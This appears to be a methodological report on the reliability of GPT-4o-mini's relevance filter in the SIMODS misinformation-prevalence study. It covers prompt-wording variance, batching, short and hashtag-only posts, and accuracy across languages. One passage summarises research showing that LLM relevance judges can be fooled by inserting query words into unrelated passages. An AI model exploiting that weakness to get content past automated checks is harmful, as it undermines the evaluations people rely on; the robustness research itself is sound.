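Suppose a filter keeps about half of all posts, and switching between equally good prompt wordings moves this share with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points (an invented figure). With 20,000 posts and one wording, the usual 95% margin of error, which covers only the sampling of posts, is ±0.7 points. Including the variation between wordings raises it to ±4.0 points, and labeling more posts could not bring it below ±3.9. Averaging over four wordings would cut it to about ±2.1.

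Messing found the same pattern in real data, in which models judged which of two chatbot answers was better. The target was the average over all the judges and prompts in the study. The usual 95% intervals contained it about as often as they should with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the intervals had narrowed around the result of one arbitrary setup.

### Many posts in one request

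The number of posts in each request can also change the labels. SIMODS sent one post at a time. Sending 25 per request would have cut the instructions from about 350 million words to 14 million. At that rate, filtering all 2.6 million posts in the first wave, instead of a sample, would have taken only about 104 million words of instructions, although the team would also have had to pay for each post's text and justification.

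Pipal and colleagues tested models on tweets about content moderation and found that most lost little accuracy with up to 100 tweets per request. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points in requests of 250 tweets or more, partly because software could no longer read many of their replies. GPT-5-nano's accuracy began to fall at five tweets per request. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even at 1,000.

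When the team also asked up to ten questions about each tweet at once, every model but GPT-5-nano stayed within 2.2 points of its accuracy on single questions. SIMODS could therefore ask about the topic, the claim and the country separately at little extra cost, and see which of them removed a post.

When a model labels several posts in one request, the other posts can influence each label. Several models sorted tweets by topic more accurately when each request contained more tweets, perhaps because the surrounding tweets made the differences between categories clearer. A post about hospital funding might look more relevant among football scores than among election news. Pipal and colleagues used a single random order throughout, so their results can't show how often this happens. A team could find out by shuffling the posts, labelling them again and counting the changes. It should also test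 the exact model it plans to use, since GPT-4o-mini wasn't among the eight tested.

### Measuring stability on 1,000 posts

Suppose a team takes 1,000 random posts that its filter has already labelled and labels them again with a paraphrase of the prompt:

| | Paraphrase: RELEVANT | Paraphrase: IRRELEVANT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: RELEVANT | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| Original: IRRELEVANT | 60 | 440 | 500 |
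| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

Sixty posts turned relevant and 20 turned irrelevant, which gives two results:

- Flip rate: (60 + 20) ÷ 1,000 = 8%
- Change in the share kept: (60 − 20) ÷ 1,000 = +4 points, from 50% to 54%

The team should report both the flip rate and the change in the share kept. If 40 posts had moved each way, the flip rate would still be 8%, but the share kept would not have changed. Over 350,000 posts, the results in the table would mean 28,000 different labels and 14,000 more posts kept. With a sample of 1,000, the 95% intervals are roughly 6.5% to 9.8% for the flip rate and 2.3 to 5.7 points for the change in the share kept.

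Some of those 80 flips might have happened without any rewording. To separate the two causes, the team can run each version of the prompt twice. Let *a* be the probability that a given post is labelled RELEVANT under the original prompt, and *b* the probability under the paraphrase. If the runs are independent:

flips between the two prompts = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

average flips between repeats of the same prompt = a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)

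difference = (a − b)²

The effect of the wording is the rate at which labels differ between two prompts minus the rate at which they differ between repeats of the same prompt, averaged over all the posts. If repeats of each prompt differ on 3% of labels and the two prompts differ on 8%, the wording accounts for the remaining 5 points. That could mean that 5% of posts switched from a near-certain label to its opposite, or that the probability of a "relevant" label changed by 0.5 for 20% of them.

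A random sample consists mostly of easy posts, and a project like SIMODS would need a separate sample for each platform and language. At 1,000 posts for each of its 24 combinations, one run takes 24,000 requests, about 7% of what the first wave needed. Because SIMODS samples by views, it should also calculate what share of views went to posts whose labels changed. Someone should read those posts too, because they may show which rule is unclear. Nakamura and colleagues found that people often disagree about the same texts that models disagree about.

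A low flip rate doesn't show that the labels are right. A filter that marked every post IRRELEVANT would have a flip rate of zero and would lose every relevant post. More realistically, a filter might treat all adverts as promotion and so discard the advert claiming that a supplement cures diabetes under every paraphrase and on every run. The flip rate would not reveal this error. The persistent errors that Casanova and colleagues found are of this sort.

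A high flip rate proves that some labels are wrong. If each post has one correct label, then whenever two prompts disagree, one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the flip rate. If 8% of labels flip, at least one of the prompts is wrong on 4% of posts or more. A low flip rate does not prove that the labels are accurate, because both prompts can make the same mistakes. With a flip rate of 1%, both could still be wrong on the same 20% of posts.

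### Keeping GPT-4o-mini or replacing it

Science Feedback had good reason to keep GPT-4o mini for its second wave, for comparability, but it won't be able to use the model for much longer. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027. The dates it lists are only three months apart, although it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but its recommendations also change quickly. In August it recommended GPT-5.6 Luna to users of GPT-5 nano, and by November it recommended GPT-6 Luna to them instead.

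Using the same model throughout kept the measurement only partly constant. Better data access raised the number of TikTok posts in the collection from about 15,000 to about 107,000, and of YouTube posts from about 15,000 to about 59,000. Prevalence also rose most on these two platforms, from about 20% to 25% on TikTok and from about 8.5% to 12% on YouTube. The rise may well be real, but an unchanged filter can make different mistakes on a different mix of posts. The model's only listed version also dates from July 2024, so by October 2025 it was labelling posts about people and events that could not have been in its training data.

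Switching to a better model may also be justified while the old one is still available. Keeping the old model's error constant helps with comparing waves, but the SIMODS figures are also meant to show how much mis/disinformation people see now, and a constant error makes every one of them wrong. If most of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes persist even with better instructions, as Casanova and colleagues found for toxicity, a different model may be the only practical way to remove them.

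The team can switch models and still compare waves if it has kept the text of its earlier posts. It can label those posts again with the new model and compare the results with GPT-4o-mini's stored labels. Fact-checkers would then need to read a sample of the posts that only the new model keeps, because nobody has reviewed them. With the fact-checkers' labels, Science Feedback could publish second-wave prevalence under both filters, and readers would know how much of any jump in the third wave came from the switch.

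Researchers have to run GPT-4o-mini itself to measure how often its labels change between identical runs, or to see how it would label posts from late 2026, so this work has to happen before the shutdown. After 14 January, OpenAI may offer some customers dedicated capacity for a retired model, but an ordinary research team should not count on it.

McLaren and colleagues use open-weight models partly because a company can alter or withdraw a closed model, and then nobody can repeat the work. With an open-weight filter, SIMODS could keep the model's files and rerun any wave years later. The model's information about current events would still go out of date and it would eventually need replacing, but the team could choose when.

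## Why are short and hashtag-only posts hard to label?

A post of three or four words gives any model very little text to classify. Its main content may be in an image, video or linked article that the model never receives. The SIMODS prompt has rules for such posts, but they conflict.

### Two rules for the same post

The prompt's IRRELEVANT list includes link teasers (a few words that invite people to click) and "extremely short posts" that state no concrete, verifiable claim in the visible text. Under an exception near the end, short and hashtag-only posts "can be considered RELEVANT" if their visible words suggest an important topic. The team gives no word count that separates short from extremely short, and "can be" allows the label without requiring it.

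An invented post that consists only of "#vaccine #sideeffects #2025" could be labeled either way. It could be IRRELEVANT because three hashtags make no claim, so the post fails the first step and matches the entry on extremely short posts. It probably fails the tie-breaker too, since few people would change their minds about vaccination after reading it. It could be RELEVANT because vaccine side effects are a health topic and the exception explicitly covers hashtag-only posts, and people usually let a specific exception override a general rule.

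The prompt's teaser example, "Trump recadre Poutine" (roughly "Trump puts Putin in his place") followed by a link, is just as hard to label. The team labels it IRRELEVANT because it has no visible claim. That is defensible, since the post doesn't specify what Trump said or when. But it does contain the claim that one president rebuked another, which a fact-checker could verify, and under the exception the topic alone could make the post RELEVANT.

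A model that followed both the exception and the example exactly would keep the three hashtags and discard the teaser, although the teaser contains more information. None of the 18 examples shows a hashtag-only post, so the model might instead generalize from the teaser to all very short posts and discard the hashtags too. I expect the labels of such posts to be among the first to change when a team rewords the prompt.

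### The keyword is already in the post

The exception has a second problem, which comes from how the team collected the posts. A word in a post is evidence of relevance only if it is more common in relevant posts than in irrelevant ones:

strength of evidence = share of relevant posts with the word ÷ share of irrelevant posts with the word

Suppose that "vaccine" appears in 5% of the relevant posts on a platform but only 0.05% of the irrelevant ones (invented figures). The word is then 100 times as common in relevant posts, so its presence is strong evidence that a post is relevant. If a team collects posts by searching for "vaccine", every post contains the word. The ratio is then 100% ÷ 100% = 1, and the word no longer helps to separate relevant posts from irrelevant ones.

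In a longer post, the other words can show whether the post is about the keyword. A café owner who writes that business has been slow "since Covid-19" is clearly writing about the café. If the same owner posts "#coffee #monday #covid19", the model has much less context for judging the keyword. The exception that lets the model infer relevance from visible topic words encourages it to keep the post because Covid-19 is a health topic. The exception therefore tends to let through the irrelevant keyword matches that the filter was meant to remove.

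The severity of this problem varies by platform. SIMODS kept a keyword only if more than half of its results were relevant, so a match is some evidence of relevance, but the model adds no evidence by noticing the same keyword again. The LinkedIn posts were a random sample, not search results, so a topic word there is real evidence. Some Instagram posts matched only on words inside an image, and their captions may contain no topic word, in which case the exception doesn't apply.

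Some hashtags, such as "#vaccine", only name a topic, while others, such as "#ClimateScam", make an accusation ("climate scam" is one of the SIMODS keywords). The prompt already has a rule that labels insinuations about institutions or the environment RELEVANT, even when they are only slogans. The exception for short posts therefore matters most for hashtags that only name a topic, which is where the circularity is worst.

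### Do models fall for matching words?

Researchers who evaluate search engines have studied a closely related problem. They ask a model whether a passage answers a search query, and the query's words play much the same role as the keyword in a SIMODS search.

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on 4,222 passages that trained judges had already graded from 0 to 3. Grades of 2 and 3 counted as relevant, and the judges gave 33% of the passages one of those grades. The table shows five of the models with the shortest of three prompts. The recall and kappa figures are approximate because they are calculated from the published scores.

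| Model | Share marked relevant | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 69% | 67% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 56% | 90% | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 49% | 94% | 0.38 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61% | 49% | 91% | 0.37 |
| Command-R+ | 84% | 39% | 99% | 0.17 |

Four of the five models marked far more passages relevant than the judges did. GPT-4o marked almost the same share as the judges and had the highest kappa, agreeing with them about as well as experienced human judges agreed with each other in earlier research. But it missed a third of the relevant passages, while GPT-4 missed a tenth. GPT-4 might therefore be the better choice for a filter like the one in SIMODS, which deletes what it rejects, despite its lower kappa.

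The models' false positives contained more of the query's words than the passages they correctly rejected (81% against 71% for GPT-4o). To test whether the words caused the errors, the team inserted the query into passages of 100 random words. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of these passages the top grade. Inserting the query words separately, which is closer to a scatter of hashtags, led to fewer errors. GPT-4o, the newest of the nine models, mostly avoided these errors.

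All the models did worse when the team inserted the query into real passages on other subjects. GPT-4 usually raised the grade of such a passage only from 0 to 1 ("related"), which still counts as irrelevant on a yes-or-no scale. A relevance filter has no such middle grade, so an inserted query could change its label. Kappa would not reliably detect this weakness, because the shortest prompt did well on kappa but was substantially easier to fool.

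*On the Use of LLMs for Relevance Labelling* (Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) extended the work with the same nine models and used their labels to compare search engines. The rankings were close to those from human labels, but the models may have favoured traditional search engines, which rely on matching words, over newer neural ones. For the same reason, a team that uses a model to decide which keywords work well might overrate literal matches.

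In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, a replication on newer models, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same bias. They tested four small open-weight models with yes-or-no labels. Depending on the model and dataset, the model called 19% to 45% of all passages relevant when the human judges did not. The opposite error affected only 2% to 11%.

The team then added one sentence to passages that both people and models had rejected. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version answered the question without using any of its words, by describing orange cyprinids that keep getting bigger. Another only listed "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of words grouped together. This second version is much like a hashtag-only post because it names the topic without making a claim about it. Gemma 3 4B graded the list about as high as the real answer, while Qwen 3 8B mostly still graded it 0. Most models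 also gave the real answer only a middling grade, perhaps because it lacked the query's words.

Yu and colleagues also had another model shorten passages without changing their meaning, and the shortened passages received lower relevance labels. In a post of three hashtags, the topic words would push the label towards RELEVANT and the brevity would push it towards IRRELEVANT, so nobody could predict the label from these experiments alone.

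GPT-4o-mini, the SIMODS model, may instead tend to reject relevant posts. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) tested it on Wikipedia articles that people had judged against detailed queries. It accepted only 57% of the relevant articles in one collection and 64% in the other, and rejected 81% to 83% of the irrelevant articles that search engines had ranked in the top 100. Llama 3.1 8B accepted more than 90% of the relevant articles, but also about 70% of those irrelevant ones.

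Saha and colleagues dispute that matching words explain the errors. Among the irrelevant articles, Llama's relevance estimates correlated only weakly with word overlap (0.26 to 0.28). But search engines had already ranked all of these articles highly, so most probably shared many words with the query, and such a narrow range of overlap would weaken the correlation. Inserting words into an unchanged passage tests the explanation more directly. The GPT-4o-mini result still suggests that a filter built on that model may lose relevant posts more often than it keeps irrelevant ones. It is unclear how far this applies to captions, because the articles were up to 160,000 bytes long.

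### What hashtags and length do in real tweets

Hashtags can also help a model, which is a good reason to have an exception. "He's the GOAT for sure!" could be about anyone, but with "#NBAFinals" it is about basketball. In *Hashtag-Guided Low-Resource Tweet Classification*, Diao, Keh and colleagues (2023) trained older kinds of classifier on tweets with and without hashtags. Across seven tasks, the average F1 was 4.6% lower on tweets without them. That average is not very reliable, because in one task only 42 of the 2,620 training tweets had no hashtags. The hashtag in the basketball example also clarifies a sentence, which a hashtag-only post doesn't have.

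In *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs*, Imran, Chen and colleagues (2024) prompted six models to sort 15,160 tweets from 19 disasters between 2016 and 2019 into nine categories, such as warnings, urgent requests and damage reports. They used a regression to estimate how features of a tweet affected the chance of a correct label.

For GPT-4o, each extra hashtag raised the odds of a correct label by about 3%, enough to move accuracy from 80% to about 80.5%. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether this effect is statistically significant, but it is tiny either way. GPT-4o was also slightly more accurate on shorter tweets. If its accuracy on a tweet were 80%, it would be about 83% on one with 100 fewer characters and otherwise the same features. The length effect was about twice as strong for Mistral 7B.

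Posts are hard to label when they leave out the claim. A short post can still be clear, as in the tweet "Bridge collapsed, two dead". A regression over ordinary disaster tweets can't show much about posts that omit the claim.

The position of hashtags seemed to matter more than their number. The models often made more errors when hashtags came in the middle of a message, and the OpenAI models were the most affected. Hashtags at the end made no significant difference. Imran and colleagues suggest that a hashtag in mid-sentence disrupts the sentence's structure. But they compared different tweets rather than moving a hashtag within the same tweet, so the tweets may have differed in other ways.

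In *Zero-Shot Classification of Crisis Tweets Using Instruction-Finetuned Large Language Models*, McDaniel, Scheele and Liu (2024) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a task closer to relevance filtering, identifying tweets that contained information relevant to a disaster. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 of 0.86, but its score ranged from about 0.95 on tweets labelled by paid workers to below 0.70 on tweets labelled by volunteers.

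The team also asked the models to choose among 16 categories, and the models did much worse. The team relabelled 75 tweets from each of three categories by hand. In the category for tweets about an individual affected by a disaster, Claude matched the original labels on only 13% of the tweets but the team's new labels on 76%. The original annotators had used a definition that included personal updates, which the prompt put in a separate category.

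SIMODS could easily have the same problem with short posts. If its fact-checkers consider a post containing only "#vaccine" irrelevant but the prompt counts it as relevant, a test would record a model error even though the disagreement is between the fact-checkers' criteria and the prompt's.

McDaniel and colleagues also found that the models mistook a few tweets for part of the prompt and replied that they had received no tweet to classify. Together with the refusals to label offensive posts, these cases came to only about ten tweets per model. A line of hashtags is probably more likely than a full sentence to cause this confusion. The researchers suggest marking more clearly where the tweet begins and ends. The SIMODS prompt puts dashes around the post, but an empty caption would still leave nothing between them. If the team sent such a post to the model, the closest rule would be the one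 that makes "Deleted/inaccessible content" IRRELEVANT, even if the image had a million views.

### When the claim is somewhere else

Two Instagram posts could share the caption "Nobody warned us about this. #vaccine", one with a chart claiming that a vaccine causes infertility and the other with a photo of a sore arm. A fact-checker would probably keep the first and might well reject the second. The SIMODS model would receive the same text for both, so it would be equally likely to label each one RELEVANT.

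If 70% of the posts with a given caption are relevant once someone sees the image, a model that reads only the caption can be right at most 70% of the time, by always answering RELEVANT. Changing the prompt can't raise that figure. The same problem arises when the model can't see linked pages, quoted posts or earlier messages in a thread. For example, the relevance of a reply that says only "This is completely false" depends on the message above it.

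The SIMODS fact-checkers had more information than the model did. Amarasinghe and colleagues removed posts that had disappeared before a fact-checker could look at them, which implies that the fact-checkers opened the original posts. Comparing their labels with the model's would therefore count the model as wrong both when it misjudged the text and when the text wasn't enough to judge the post.

A team can measure how often the text of a short post is too little to label it by having fact-checkers label the same posts twice, first from the text alone and then from the whole post. If they change the label on 50 of 200 posts, a text-only filter can't be expected to match the final labels on much more than 75% of the posts.

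The model's justification can make a post seem to contain a claim that it doesn't. The SIMODS format requires the model to name the key claim, so for "#vaccine #sideeffects #2025" it might write that the post claims vaccines caused side effects in 2025, though the post doesn't claim that. For the Instagram caption, it might write that the authorities concealed a danger, although the caption mentions no authorities. A reviewer who reads the justification first could easily read the invented claim into the post.

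Models sometimes add text even when told to copy. In another part of their study, Saha and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to extract the relevant passages from articles word for word. On one collection, about 30% of the 14,574 extracts had at least 10 characters that weren't in the article, and about 11% had at least 100. The researchers did not consider this a serious problem, and it probably isn't for long articles, but 100 added characters would be more than three times the length of a 30-character post.

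Making the model quote the claim before it chooses a label would help. For a hashtag-only post, it could quote only the hashtags, so both the team and its software could detect that there was no claim.

### What could be done about them

A third label could cover posts that the model can't judge from the text, like the "Don't know" option that the SIMODS fact-checkers had. All the search and crisis studies described above required an answer, so they don't show how often a model would use such a label.

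In the tests by Yu and colleagues, every model gave an average probability above 95% to its wrong yes-or-no labels as well as its right ones. Models that assign such high probabilities to wrong labels may rarely choose "cannot tell". The models tested were small, and larger ones may do better.

Software could make this decision more reliably. It could remove the hashtags, links, account names and emojis from each post and set the post aside if fewer than, say, five words remained. The threshold would be arbitrary but the same on every run. Some posts that make a clear claim, such as "Bridge collapsed, two dead", would also be set aside, which would add a little reading time. The team would still have to decide what to do with all the posts set aside. If it deleted them, the third label would have the same effect as IRRELEVANT.

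Another remedy is to give the model the missing context. McDaniel and colleagues tested this by including tweets' images where there were any and, separately, by adding a description of the disaster under way. Neither significantly changed the scores for whether a tweet was informative.

The result is discouraging, but disaster tweets usually state in words what has happened, so the image often adds little. Images probably matter more for a three-word Instagram caption. In Jamie and colleagues' study of breast cancer videos, GPT-5.4-nano worked from screenshots and agreed fairly well with people, so a model can at least use images. A few frames from a TikTok or YouTube video might also recover claims that appear only as on-screen text, which a speech transcript would miss.

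For replies, a team could give the model the text of the thread. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of how model labels distort patterns in online conversation, includes Claude models that labelled comments both with and without the comment they answered. The study is about toxicity, but a team could run the same comparison for relevance. For teasers, a team could add the headline and first paragraph of the linked article, which would probably be enough to label "Trump recadre Poutine".

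Rewriting the rules would take less work. Instead of its two conflicting rules, the SIMODS prompt could use a single rule that a hashtag-only post is RELEVANT if its hashtags make or imply a claim, as "#ClimateScam" does, but not if they only name a topic. This would remove the circularity, but it would also discard captions whose claim is in the image, so it would work best with a separate check of posts that have media attached.

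Adding more examples may not help much. In the study by Imran and colleagues, GPT-4o's F1 was 0.76 with no examples and 0.74 with ten per category.

A team can also test whether a label depends on the search keyword by removing the keyword and labeling the post again. If "#coffee #monday #covid19" changes from RELEVANT to IRRELEVANT without "#covid19", the label depended on that keyword alone. A post about vaccination policy should usually keep its label, because the rest of its text is about the same subject. The test works less well for hashtag-only posts that really are about the keyword, since removing it may leave nothing to label. Systems that match posts to existing fact-checks can make a related mistake by matching two texts that share a topic but not a claim.

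Whichever rule a team adopts, it needs a separate error rate for short posts. Suppose short posts are 5% of a collection, and the filter labels 60% of them and 90% of the rest correctly. Its overall accuracy is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 90% = 88.5%, which hides the low accuracy on short posts. A random test set of 250 posts, the size SIMODS used to develop its prompt, would include about 12 or 13 short ones, too few to measure that accuracy reliably.

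Fact-checkers could instead open 200 short posts that the filter had discarded and review each one in full. If 60 turned out to be relevant, the 95% interval for the relevant share would run from 24% to 37%. Even with such a small sample, the error would be clear enough to act on. The team should also add up the views on those 60 posts.

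## Are the labels as good in other languages as in English?

Most of the posts that SIMODS filtered were in French, Spanish, Polish, Slovak or Czech, but the team wrote its prompt for GPT-4o-mini in English. The prompt included a few French examples but none in the other four languages, so the model had to label Slovak posts, for instance, without seeing how the team would label one.

A model can misread idioms in a post. The invented French post "L'amour, je suis vacciné" literally means "Love, I'm vaccinated", but the writer means they have had enough of love. A search for "vacciné" would find the post, and a model that missed the idiom might keep it as a health post.

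A model can also understand a post's language but misjudge which country the post concerns, or whether that country matters to the project. A Spanish post complaining that hospital waiting lists have doubled could come from Seville or Mexico City, and the SIMODS model received no account name or location from which to determine the country. Polish and Slovak posts pose this problem less often, because most speakers of those languages live in Europe. Translating the posts would help with idioms but would not identify the country.

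### How many irrelevant posts got through in each language?

The tables in Amarasinghe and colleagues put a ceiling on this number. Besides the usual prevalence figure, they give false posts as a share of all the posts that fact-checkers labelled. Dividing this second figure by the first cancels out the false posts:

(false ÷ all labelled) ÷ (false ÷ (false + credible + unverifiable)) = (false + credible + unverifiable) ÷ all labelled

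| Language | False, as a share of all labelled posts | False, as a share of false, credible and unverifiable posts | Share that were false, credible or unverifiable | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 10.9% | 17.5% | 62% | 38% |
| Polish | 3.5% | 6.0% | 58% | 42% |
| Slovak | 5.1% | 7.6% | 67% | 33% |
| Spanish | 2.4% | 5.0% | 48% | 52% |

The remainder includes every post that the model kept and the fact-checkers then marked Irrelevant, but also Abusive and Borderline posts, which are on topic, and a few in other categories such as "Don't know". The share of false positives among the kept posts therefore can't be higher than the remainder, and is probably well below it. The team drew the sample by views, so these figures describe widely seen posts more than typical ones. With nearly 3,000 posts per language, chance and rounding could move each figure by two or three points, far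 less than the gap between Slovak and Spanish.

Science Feedback also published the share of problematic posts (false, borderline or abusive) on each platform, which makes it possible to take the on-topic posts out of the remainder:

(borderline + abusive) ÷ (false + credible + unverifiable) = (problematic share − prevalence) ÷ (1 − problematic share)

On Facebook, the ratio of borderline and abusive posts to false, credible and unverifiable posts is (0.268 − 0.134) ÷ (1 − 0.268), or about 0.18. False, credible and unverifiable posts made up about 60% of the Facebook sample, so borderline and abusive posts made up about 11%, which reduces the remainder from 40% to 29%. The same calculation gives a remainder of about 11% on X, 26% on Instagram, 33% on TikTok, 34% on YouTube and a little over 40% on LinkedIn.

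The average across the six platforms is about 29%, which would make the filter's precision roughly 71% by the fact-checkers' standard. That is below the 83% the team allowed for in the second wave. At 71%, 600 posts would yield only about 425 usable ones.

The problematic share is not available in the same form for each language, so the ceilings by language can't be lowered in the same way. Spanish still looks worse than average. Its remainder would fall to 29% only if borderline and abusive posts made up 23% of the Spanish sample, about twice their average share. Spanish also had the lowest prevalence of mis/disinformation of the four languages. Counting the Irrelevant labels by language in the public annotated dataset would replace these ceilings with exact figures.

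The low share of usable posts in Spanish also makes the Spanish results less precise. On Facebook, only about a third of the Spanish sample was false, credible or unverifiable. The published prevalence of 3.5% is therefore based on about 170 posts, about six of them false, and has a 95% interval of 1.6% to 7.5%.

A low ceiling on irrelevant posts doesn't prove that a filter works well in a language. A filter that handled Slovak poorly and deleted every post with an uncertain label would also let few irrelevant posts through.

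### Posts about the wrong part of the world

Spanish posts about Latin America must account for some of the high Spanish remainder, since Science Feedback had fact-checkers mark any leftover posts of this kind as Irrelevant.

Latin American posts don't seem to be the main cause, though. The team filtered Facebook posts by both country and language, and LinkedIn supplied posts only from accounts in the four countries. On Instagram, the team could filter only by language, so Latin American posts should have been most common there. Yet about half of the Spanish Instagram sample was false, credible or unverifiable, compared with about a third on Facebook and LinkedIn. French has the same problem with posts about Africa, but its remainder is smaller than Polish's.

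Promotional posts probably explain part of the difference between languages. Science Feedback's example of an Irrelevant post is a LinkedIn advert for insurance for people with breast cancer, which the filter let through despite its rule against promotion. The fact-checkers may also have applied the label differently. Each country had its own team, so if one team used the Irrelevant label more readily, the results would look the same as if the filter worked less well in that language.

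Some of the errors that geography does cause happen because the prompt's "very local" rule is narrower than the fact-checkers' rule. The table applies both rules to four posts. The first two come from the prompt's examples, and the other two are invented.

| Post | Prompt | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| The head of a Colombian town talks about crime there | IRRELEVANT | Irrelevant |
| The American football league MLS bans Lionel Messi's bodyguard (in French) | RELEVANT | Probably Irrelevant, as sport |
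| Mexico's government cuts its health budget (in Spanish) | Probably RELEVANT | Irrelevant |
| Migrants reach Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast | Should be RELEVANT | On topic |

The MLS example may be especially harmful. Under it, a decision by an American sports league with no obvious effect on Europe counts as relevant if an institution made it and gave a reason. A model that generalised from this example would also keep a post about the Mexican budget.

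The model could also wrongly reject the Ceuta post. Migration is one of the project's five topics, but a model that considered only location might treat the news as local and outside Europe. The same could happen to a post about an epidemic in Réunion, a French department in the Indian Ocean. Fact-checkers wouldn't see the rejected posts, so the Irrelevant labels can't show how often this happens.

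The team searched X for Slovak posts with a Czech language filter, which could have brought in posts that didn't matter to Slovaks. But about 89% of the Slovak sample on X was false, credible or unverifiable, so at most about 11% was irrelevant. Either the search brought in few such posts, or the fact-checkers accepted most Czech news as relevant.

A team could prevent many of these errors by having the model name the country a post concerns, with "cannot tell" as an option, and having software check the answer against a list of places that count, including Ceuta and Réunion. A wrong country would then be visible in the output, and the team could change the list without running the model again. Where a platform supplies the account's location, the prompt could include it.

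Exact rules are also safer than instructions to a model for separating languages. Vykopal, Hyben and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims*, asked a search model in plain English for fact-checks in a particular language. On average, its results shared only 17% of their entries with those from a simple filter on the language field. The search model only compares texts for similarity and is much less capable than GPT-4o-mini, but there is no reason to use any model when software can look up the language.

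### Do models label worse in some languages?

For SIMODS, Science Feedback tested whether models could reproduce the fact-checkers' labels, mainly on Facebook and LinkedIn posts. The best models identified mis/disinformation with an accuracy of 50% to 70%, depending on the language. This suggests that language can matter a great deal, but the models were judging truth, not relevance, and differences between the fact-checking teams could explain some of the range.

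Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, tested language models in 20 languages on a task closer to relevance filtering. Fact-checkers often want to know whether someone has already checked a claim. Software can search a database for the fact-checked claims that most resemble a post, but many of the results are irrelevant, so a language model labels each one relevant or irrelevant. A claim counts as relevant if the post implies it and it could help to verify the post. This question is narrower than the SIMODS one, but the model uses the same two labels and also filters out bad search results.

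The researchers paired each of 40 posts per language with the ten closest claims in the same language, which made 8,000 pairs. They added 8,000 pairs in which the post and the claim were in different languages. Human annotators marked 16% of the pairs relevant. Their agreement with one another on test questions was only about 0.6, measured by kappa.

Seven open-weight models then labelled the pairs using five kinds of prompt. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the relevant and irrelevant labels, multiplied by 100. A model that called every pair irrelevant would score about 46. The best combinations of model and prompt scored a little over 80.

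The models did worst mostly on Slavic languages, Hungarian and Burmese. That matters for SIMODS, because Polish, Slovak and Czech are all Slavic. But differences between the languages persisted when the models received English translations of everything. If the gap came only from trouble reading Polish, translation should have removed most of it. Some of it must therefore come from the posts, such as their mix of topics or how closely the wrong claims resembled the right ones, so a lower score in one language doesn't prove that the model reads that language badly.

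The number of languages a developer lists for a model was also a poor guide to its scores. Mistral Large officially covers 11 languages and averaged 78.0 on pairs of posts and claims in the same language. Command R+ covers 23 and averaged 73.9, and the larger Qwen 2.5 covers 29 and averaged 73.2. Scores fell by about 4.5 points on average when the post and the claim were in different languages.

Vykopal and colleagues also read 420 of the wrong answers in which a model had written out its reasoning. In about 65% of them, the model had called a claim relevant only because it shared a topic with the post. This was especially common with Covid-19 and vaccination, and when the post and the claim quoted the same person. Keyword matches cause a similar mistake in short posts. The mistake has little to do with language, so better translation would not fix it, but a prompt that asked which claim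 the post makes might fix it.

In about 7% of the errors, the model's reasoning contradicted itself. Other errors involved posts that referred to an image the model couldn't see. When asked for step-by-step reasoning in English, the smaller Llama 3.1 replied in another language 37% of the time and the larger one 28%. If a filter's software looks for an exact word and the model writes "IRRELEVANTE" for a Spanish post, the software might reject the reply or mishandle the post, so a team should count unreadable replies separately for each language.

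All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so they are a fair comparison for GPT-4o-mini, which is from the same period. Newer models probably perform better in Slovak.

### How many relevant items does a multilingual filter lose?

In the study that tested the search model, Vykopal and colleagues also tested filtering on 100 posts in each of ten languages, including all five SIMODS languages and English. For each post, software retrieved the 50 most similar fact-checked claims, and a language model picked out the relevant ones.

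| Model | Irrelevant claims removed | Relevant claims lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 90.2% | 15.4% |
| Command R+ | 85.8% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.8% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3% | 21.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.1% | 21.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.1% | 24.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 90.8% | 30.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.2% | 43.9% |

The models removed similar shares of the irrelevant claims but differed greatly in how many relevant ones they kept. Qwen 2.5 7B removed the most irrelevant claims but also lost nearly half of the relevant ones. A team that chose the model with the fewest irrelevant claims in its results would have picked the worst one for a filter whose rejections nobody reads.

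The dataset links each post to only about one fact-check on average, so a model that removes 90% of the irrelevant claims leaves a fact-checker with about five of them per post instead of about 49. The measured share of irrelevant claims removed may be slightly too low. The reference labels come from links in fact-checkers' published articles, which are incomplete, so some claims counted as wrongly kept were probably relevant. The figures for relevant claims wrongly removed are more reliable, because a claim with a link was almost certainly relevant.

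These rates combine all ten languages, so they don't show in which languages the models lost the most. They also can't be applied directly to SIMODS, where the model judged one post at a time against general rules.

Both studies assign each post a single language, but a Polish post may have English hashtags, and a Slovak video may include a clip of a Czech politician. SIMODS also accepted posts in English in every country. The prompt has no rule for posts that mix languages, and a team that collects many of them would need to test them separately.

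### Does translating the posts first help?

Vykopal and colleagues compared original posts and claims with English versions from Google Translate. Averaged over the prompts that they tried in both forms, translation raised the score on same-language pairs by about 3 points for the four large models and 5 points for the three small ones. The averages conceal a pattern that is more useful to someone choosing a setup:

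| Model and prompt | Original language | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Command R+, task description | 83.2 | 81.9 |
| Mistral Large, task description and ten examples | 82.5 | 81.6 |
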